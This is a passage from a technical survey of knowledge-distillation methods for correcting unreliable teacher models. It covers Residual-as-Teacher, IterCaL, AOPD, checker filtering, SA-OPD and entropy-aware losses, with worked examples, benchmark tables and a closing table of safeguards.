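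An early attempt to correct unreliable teachers came from Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Not Blindly Imitate the Teacher*. They wrote the usual loss as a series and changed its first terms. If the student gives the target token a probability of S, the series is

$$-\log S = (1-S) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-S)^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}(1-S)^3 + \dots$$

Changing the weights of these terms is equivalent to training on a different "proxy teacher", which is meant to be closer to the truth. The method improved distillation on five data sets. But the series contains no information about the truth, so a developer needs some evidence about the right answers to choose the weights well.

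### True labels on related inputs

A developer may have true labels for some inputs, such as clear photos, but need a student for others, such as blurry ones. The usual approach is to train a teacher on the labelled photos and have the student copy its answers on the rest. Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, use the teacher to estimate the student's remaining error instead:

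1. The student predicts answers for the labelled inputs. Subtracting the true answers gives its errors.
2. The developer retrains the teacher to predict those errors from the inputs.
3. The retrained teacher estimates the student's error on each unlabelled input.
4. The developer subtracts a fraction η of each estimate from the student's current prediction, retrains the student on the results, and goes back to the first step.

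Suppose the right answer is 10, and the teacher is biased so that it predicts only half of any quantity it learns. A student that copies the teacher's answer learns 5. With the new method, a student that starts at 0 with η = 1 improves like this:

| Round | Student's prediction | True error | Teacher's estimate | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −10 | −5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | −5 | −2.5 | 7.5 |
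| 3 | 7.5 | −2.5 | −1.25 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 8.75 | −1.25 | −0.625 | 9.375 |

After ten rounds the prediction is 9.99. The teacher is just as biased and still misses half of the remaining error, but that error is now very small. This works only if the teacher can detect some of the remaining error. The teacher that Hara and Hino studied cannot represent part of the truth at all, so it would estimate that part of the error as zero, and the student would never correct it.

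For losses based on squared error, and under a convexity assumption, Yamamoto and Wainwright prove a bound that in its simplest form is

$$\text{mean}\,(\text{student} - \text{best student})^2 \le \text{mean}\,(\text{true remaining error} - \text{teacher's estimate})^2$$

The best student is the one that the same design could reach with full knowledge of the truth on the unlabelled inputs.

They also prove that the two methods can behave very differently as the number of labels n grows. In this proof, both models use kernel ridge regression, a standard way to fit smooth curves that deliberately shrinks patterns to avoid fitting noise, and the teacher always shrinks them by the same amount. In the worst case, the error from copying the teacher stays above a fixed level however large n is. The error of the new method shrinks at least in proportion to

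$$n^{-2\beta/(2\alpha+1)}$$

where α and β describe how quickly patterns weaken in the labelled and unlabelled inputs. If both are 1, 1,000 times as many labels cut the error bound by a factor of 100. No method using the same data can beat this rate by more than a constant factor. A developer who could simply reduce the teacher's shrinkage as more labels arrived might not need the method, so the result matters most when the teacher's bias is hard to change.

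The main experiment on real data used ImageNette, a set of about 13,000 photos in ten classes. Yamamoto and Wainwright pixelated or distorted the unlabelled photos to five degrees and used small networks as teachers. Copying the teacher worked slightly better when the distortion was mild, but the new method worked better as the distortion increased. For one kind of distortion, the new method's advantage was much larger with the more biased teacher.

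Nobody appears to have tried the method on language models. It would take a lot of compute, because the teacher has to be retrained in every round, and a developer who can only buy text from another company's model could not use it.

### Rewards from another domain

Sometimes a developer can check answers in one domain but not in the one where the student will be used. *Iterative Calibration and Learning* (Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi, 2026) proposes IterCaL for this case. It keeps the original teacher unchanged and uses rewards from the first domain to adjust a copy, which then teaches the student in the second domain.

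In each round, the teacher writes part of an answer to a question from the first domain and proposes the next token. The student proposes an alternative. A third, pretrained model chooses between the two tokens according to its own probabilities and finishes the answer, and a checker gives that answer a reward R between 0 and 1. The comparison then counts with probability

$$e^{(R-1)/\lambda}$$

where λ controls how much staying close to the pretrained model matters relative to reward. If the comparison counts, the adjusted teacher moves towards the chosen token. The student then trains on its own text in the second domain, using reverse KL and the adjusted teacher's scores.

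When λ is 1, a comparison that leads to a right answer (R = 1) always counts, and one that leads to a wrong answer (R = 0) counts 37 per cent of the time. Suppose the pretrained model chooses equally often between two tokens, one that always leads to a right answer and one that always leads to a wrong answer. Then 73 per cent of the comparisons that count favour the first token.

Hu and colleagues prove that a student that copies its teacher directly can remain a fixed gap behind the best possible student, even when the teacher is better than any student could be. Their example has eight yes-or-no questions in two groups of four. The right answers are yes, yes, no, yes in the first group and yes, yes, no, no in the second. The student can't tell the questions in a group apart, so it must give all four the same probability of "yes".

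The teacher gives the right answer a probability of 0.73 on the first three questions in each group. On the fourth it leans slightly towards "yes" in both groups (0.56 and 0.53), which is right in the first and wrong in the second. These are the results:

| Model | "Yes" in first group | "Yes" in second group | Expected share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Varies by question | Varies by question | 67.7% |
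| Best student | 0.62 | 0.50 | 53.1% |
| Student that copies the teacher | 0.58 | 0.57 | 51.9% |

The "best" student here balances reward against staying close to a pretrained model that gives each answer 0.5. Adding a penalty for moving away from that model doesn't help the copying student, because the penalty pulls both of the student's probabilities towards 0.5 and never produces the pair 0.62 and 0.50. More training doesn't help either. The gap in this example is only about one percentage point, so the theorem shows that such a gap can persist, but not that it is usually large.

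IterCaL's student converges to the best student, but the guaranteed rate is slow. The bound on its shortfall is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds. Running 1,000 rounds takes only 1,000 reward checks but about 1.5 million student responses.

The guarantee also assumes that one adjustment to the teacher is right for both domains. That is more plausible for two kinds of mathematics than for mathematics and medical advice. If this assumption isn't exactly true, the shortfall can grow by up to 2λHδ, where H is the maximum answer length in tokens and δ is the adjusted teacher's largest error in the log-probability of any token in the second domain. If λ is 0.1, H is 1,000 and δ is 0.01, this comes to 2, although rewards range only from 0 to 1. So the guarantee is of little use for long answers unless the domains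 match very closely. Hu and colleagues leave tests on language models to future work.

### Following the teacher only where it helps

Even a correct teacher can give a student bad guidance. It may begin a clever solution that it could finish itself but the student can't. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *When to Follow the Teacher*, therefore weight each of the teacher's choices by its advantage, A(a). This is the student's chance of success if it writes token a and then continues by itself, minus its average chance of success from that point. Their method, advantage-based on-policy distillation (AOPD), maximises

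$$\sum_a T(a)\,A(a)\,\log S(a)$$

at each point in the student's text. Without A(a), this would be ordinary forward KL.

Suppose the student must choose between a clever method and a plodding one:

| | Clever | Plodding |
|---|---|---|
| Student's probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Teacher's probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Student's chance of success | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Advantage | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Weight in forward KL | 0.8 | 0.2 |
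| Weight in AOPD | −0.16 | +0.04 |

The student starts with a 40 per cent chance of success. In the simplified update that Sabbaghi and colleagues analyse, one step of size 0.1 lowers this to 38.9 per cent under forward KL and raises it to 40.4 per cent under AOPD. They prove that a small enough AOPD step never lowers the expected reward, while a forward KL step can lower it even if the teacher is better overall.

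Agrawal and colleagues proved that a small step on a similar loss always helps when the teacher is better on average. The difference probably comes from tasks with several steps, where the teacher's first choice may help only if the teacher also makes the later choices. This problem doesn't arise in their proof because it holds the texts fixed.

Measuring every advantage directly would require the student to finish its answer many times from every token. Sabbaghi and colleagues instead estimate the advantages from complete answers, comparing each answer's reward with the average reward of the student's other attempts at the same problem. When an answer succeeds, training makes the student's tokens more likely, especially those the teacher also favours, and makes the teacher's alternatives less likely. When an answer fails, training does the reverse.

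These are some results, in per cent, for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student that learned mathematics from a 4-billion-parameter teacher and programming from an 8-billion-parameter one.

| Training | AIME'24 | AMC | HMMT | HumanEval (code) | MultiPL-E (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 40.1 | 5.8 | 68.3 | 31.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 22.3 | 51.4 | 10.6 | 71.8 | 31.1 |
| Distillation, forward KL | 32.1 | 61.8 | 16.0 | 71.3 | 33.3 |
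| Distillation, reverse KL | 32.6 | 61.0 | 14.2 | 68.3 | 33.2 |
| Distillation plus reinforcement learning | 25.0 | 55.8 | 12.1 | 71.5 | 31.0 |
| AOPD | 35.0 | 65.1 | 15.8 | 74.4 | 32.5 |

AOPD was best on three of these five tests. Simply adding a reward to distillation did worse than distillation alone on all three mathematics tests. This fits another of the paper's proofs, that for any weight a developer gives distillation in such a mixture, there is some task where a small step lowers the reward. The methods used different sampling settings, which may account for some of the differences in scores.

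The gains were less consistent when the teacher was the student itself with extra information in its prompt. AOPD raised an 8-billion-parameter student's AIME'24 score to 52.1 per cent, compared with 41.7 for ordinary self-distillation. But AOPD lowered a 4-billion-parameter student's score on one set of biology questions from 36 to 32 per cent, while ordinary self-distillation raised it to 44. That set had only 50 questions, so each was worth two percentage points.

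To test how often the teacher's choices help, Sabbaghi and colleagues replaced one token in each of 512 student answers with the teacher's most probable token and let the student finish from there. Where the two models disagreed most, the replacement turned a wrong answer into a right one 9.6 per cent of the time and a right answer into a wrong one 9.8 per cent of the time. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because replacing any token can send a long answer in a new direction. Still, strong disagreement with the teacher is not a reliable sign that the student is wrong.

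The reward also determines which errors AOPD can correct. If a teacher's habit has no effect on the reward, its average weight is zero, so AOPD doesn't directly train the student to copy it. That would filter out an irrelevant false remark, but also a useful habit that the checker doesn't measure, such as explaining the answer clearly.

### Filtering the teacher's text

The simplest way to use a checker is to discard the teacher's wrong answers before the student trains. If the teacher answers the Australian question 1,000 times, checking against the correct capital removes about 700 answers and leaves about 300, all "Canberra". This only works if the teacher is sometimes right. If it had written "Sydney" every time, no answers would be left to train on.

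*Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) measured the effect of filtering when a model acts as its own teacher and checker. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote up to eight solutions to each question. It then checked each solution in three ways, including for factuality and correctness, and repeated each check up to five times. Only solutions that passed every check entered the training data.

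In programming, training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse on both versions of the test, and training on filtered ones improved it. In mathematics, the strictest filter with eight solutions per question gave the best results, raising scores by 10.0 points on AIME 2026 and 6.7 on HMMT. A strict filter was less useful when the model wrote only a few solutions, because too few passed.

These gains came without any outside source. Removing a systematic error requires one, but a model can reject its own less consistent mistakes without it. If a model accepts a certain wrong solution half the time, fifteen independent judgements will all be favourable only about once in 33,000 tries. If it accepts a different wrong solution 95 per cent of the time, that solution will pass all fifteen 46 per cent of the time, as often as a right solution that the model finds equally convincing. So self-checking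 can remove the errors a model is unsure about, but it leaves those the model consistently accepts.

Even an accurate checker may test only part of a response. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) describes a coding checker that extracts and runs the program, while the student trains on the whole response. A correct program followed by unrelated text therefore passes. In a similar mathematics example, the teacher correctly calculated that someone could paint a fifth of a wall in nine minutes, then started discussing spelling. Keeping the correct response with the highest probability under the teacher avoided the problem in these cases, but this rule sometimes favours repetitive text.

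A right answer can also come with an explanation that teaches the student badly. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) cites work by Lee and colleagues in which teachers wrote explanations after seeing the answer, and these explanations harmed distillation even though the final answers were correct. Discarding reasoning because it ends in a wrong answer can remove useful training text. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) cites several studies in which students learned from reasoning with wrong answers. In one, deleting or shuffling the steps did more damage than wrong answers did. In another, by Lippmann and Yang, students improved when trained on text with wrong answers but improved more when the answers were right.

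Text without a single final answer has to be filtered in smaller pieces. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) removes individual incorrect claims from a model's documents, then merges the remaining claims into new training text. Even removing every false claim wouldn't stop a student from learning to guess when it lacks its teacher's knowledge, or from picking up traits through unrelated data, as in the owl experiment.

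### Warning signs in the models' own probabilities

Some methods need no labels or checker and rely on patterns in the teacher's and student's probabilities. Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Teachers Mislead*, look for scores that reflect a teacher's general habits more than the question. They compute the disagreement between teacher and student at each token, then compute it again with the prompt removed and the student's response unchanged. Their method, SA-OPD, ignores a token if the disagreement is large but hardly changes without the prompt. For example:

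| Token | Disagreement with prompt | Without prompt | Change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Therefore" | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 | Ignore |
| "7" | 4.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | Keep |
| "the" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | Keep, since it has little effect |

In tests with models that read images and text, SA-OPD raised average scores over standard on-policy distillation from 50.5 to 54.0 per cent on visual understanding and from 60.4 to 63.5 on visual reasoning. In mathematics, the average rose from 28.5 to 30.4. Both parts of the rule seem to matter. On a set of geometry problems, the student scored 67.2 with no filter and 67.6 when the filter removed random tokens. Removing the tokens with the largest disagreements gave 69.8, removing those least affected by the prompt gave 69.0, and using both conditions gave 72.2.

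In a sample from the visual tasks, most of the ignored tokens were words that had already appeared in the response, so the method may partly work by reducing the influence of repetition. It could also weaken a bias that doesn't depend on the prompt, such as a preference for "he" after the response has mentioned a surgeon. But it would keep the teacher's preference for "Sydney", because that preference depends on the question about Australia. A false belief about a specific subject can be indistinguishable from a useful correction that also depends on the question.

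Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, change the loss where the teacher is unsure:

$$\text{loss} = \text{reverse KL} + \begin{cases}\text{forward KL} & \text{if } H(T) > 0.8\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

H(T) is the teacher's entropy. The added forward KL counters the mode-seeking of reverse KL. After standard on-policy distillation, only 6.8 per cent of a student's tokens had an entropy of at least 1, compared with 18.5 per cent of the teacher's.

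The table shows gains in percentage points over standard on-policy distillation, averaged across six mathematics tests. All three students learned from an 8-billion-parameter teacher.

| Student's parameters | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in eight tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | +1.16 | +1.37 |
| 1.7 billion | +0.99 | +2.39 |
| 4 billion | +1.80 | +5.05 |

The larger gains over eight tries fit the idea that the method preserves variety. It isn't designed to correct false statements. When the teacher is confidently wrong, its entropy is low, so the method applies the usual reverse KL. Forward KL easily passed on planted errors, but the method wouldn't add it in the list-scoring experiment. A choice there between stopping with probability 0.2 and continuing with probability 0.8 has an entropy of 0.50, which is below the threshold. The student would be more likely to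 learn a rare error that appears among several plausible tokens, because the entropy there can be higher.

Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (2026), in *Distilling What Matters*, use nearly the opposite rule. They apply forward KL where the teacher is at least as confident as the student and reverse KL otherwise. They also skip updates when the teacher's predictions are unusually unstable and the student's are not. They measure instability by randomly switching off parts of each network.

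Both groups of researchers report gains, but on different tasks, so the gains alone don't show which rule handles a teacher's errors correctly. Sengupta and colleagues also had another model rate the factuality of students' answers in five student-teacher pairs. Students trained with their switching loss averaged 22.8 out of 100, and those trained with the best fixed loss averaged 22.5, which is little evidence that the switching rule singles out false statements.

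### Which safeguard for which failure

The table covers the main safeguards tested in distillation. "None" in the third column means the method needs only the teacher, the student and their text.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Outside information needed | Main cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh responses or more varied prompts | Teacher hacking on repeated data | None, except new prompts | More generation | Fairly consistent on three tasks, but only in small T5 models |
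| Reverse KL on the student's text | Rare teacher errors | None | Slower learning of new facts | Strong for planted errors in short runs; some pass in longer ones |
| Tests on sampled answers | Inherited errors that greedy decoding hides | A way to recognise each error | Thousands of samples for rare errors | Strong for detection, but corrects nothing |
| Teacher from a different model family | Traits hidden in unrelated data | Which model wrote the text | Fewer possible teachers | Large reduction; a small effect may remain |
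| Adaptive-SeqKD | Loops and memorised text | None | 200 steps of teacher training | Good for loops, weak for memorisation; translation only |
| Penalty for leaving an earlier copy of the model | Loss of known facts | A saved copy from before the damage | Running a second model | Good in controlled tests |
| Class-by-class weight on true labels | Confident errors on hard classes | True labels | Low | Helped in many tests of classifiers |
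| Student's likely tokens added to the loss | Habits that neither teacher has | None | 16% more time per step | One experiment on tool use |
| Confidence targets from the student's success rate | Overconfidence | Usually a checker | Several attempts per problem | Better calibration in all eight main comparisons, but still poor |
| Masking or warm-up | Runaway length | None | Discarded responses or extra teacher text | Mixed across model pairs |
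| Equivalent end tokens | Students that can't stop | Which tokens end a response | Very low | Good in several model families; doesn't explain every case |
| TIDE | Loops and missing endings | None | Comparing more tokens | Large gain in one pair, small in another |
| Cap on extrapolation | Overshooting the teacher | None | Low | One training run per setting |
| Residual-as-Teacher | Systematic teacher bias | True labels on related inputs | Retraining the teacher every round | Proofs and small tests; no language models |
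| IterCaL | Teacher bias where answers can't be checked | Rewards in a related domain | Very many student responses | Proofs only |
| AOPD | Guidance the student can't use | A reward for finished answers | Several attempts per problem | Gains on most tests, with exceptions |
| Filtering by a checker | Wrong final answers | A checker; self-checking is weaker | Discarded text | Clear benefit in code; misses flaws outside the checked part |
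| SA-OPD | Habits that ignore the prompt | None | Scoring each response twice | Moderate gains; no direct test on false beliefs |
| Entropy-aware distillation | Loss of variety | None | Extra loss on 15 to 20% of tokens | Moderate gains in mathematics; not aimed at false statements |
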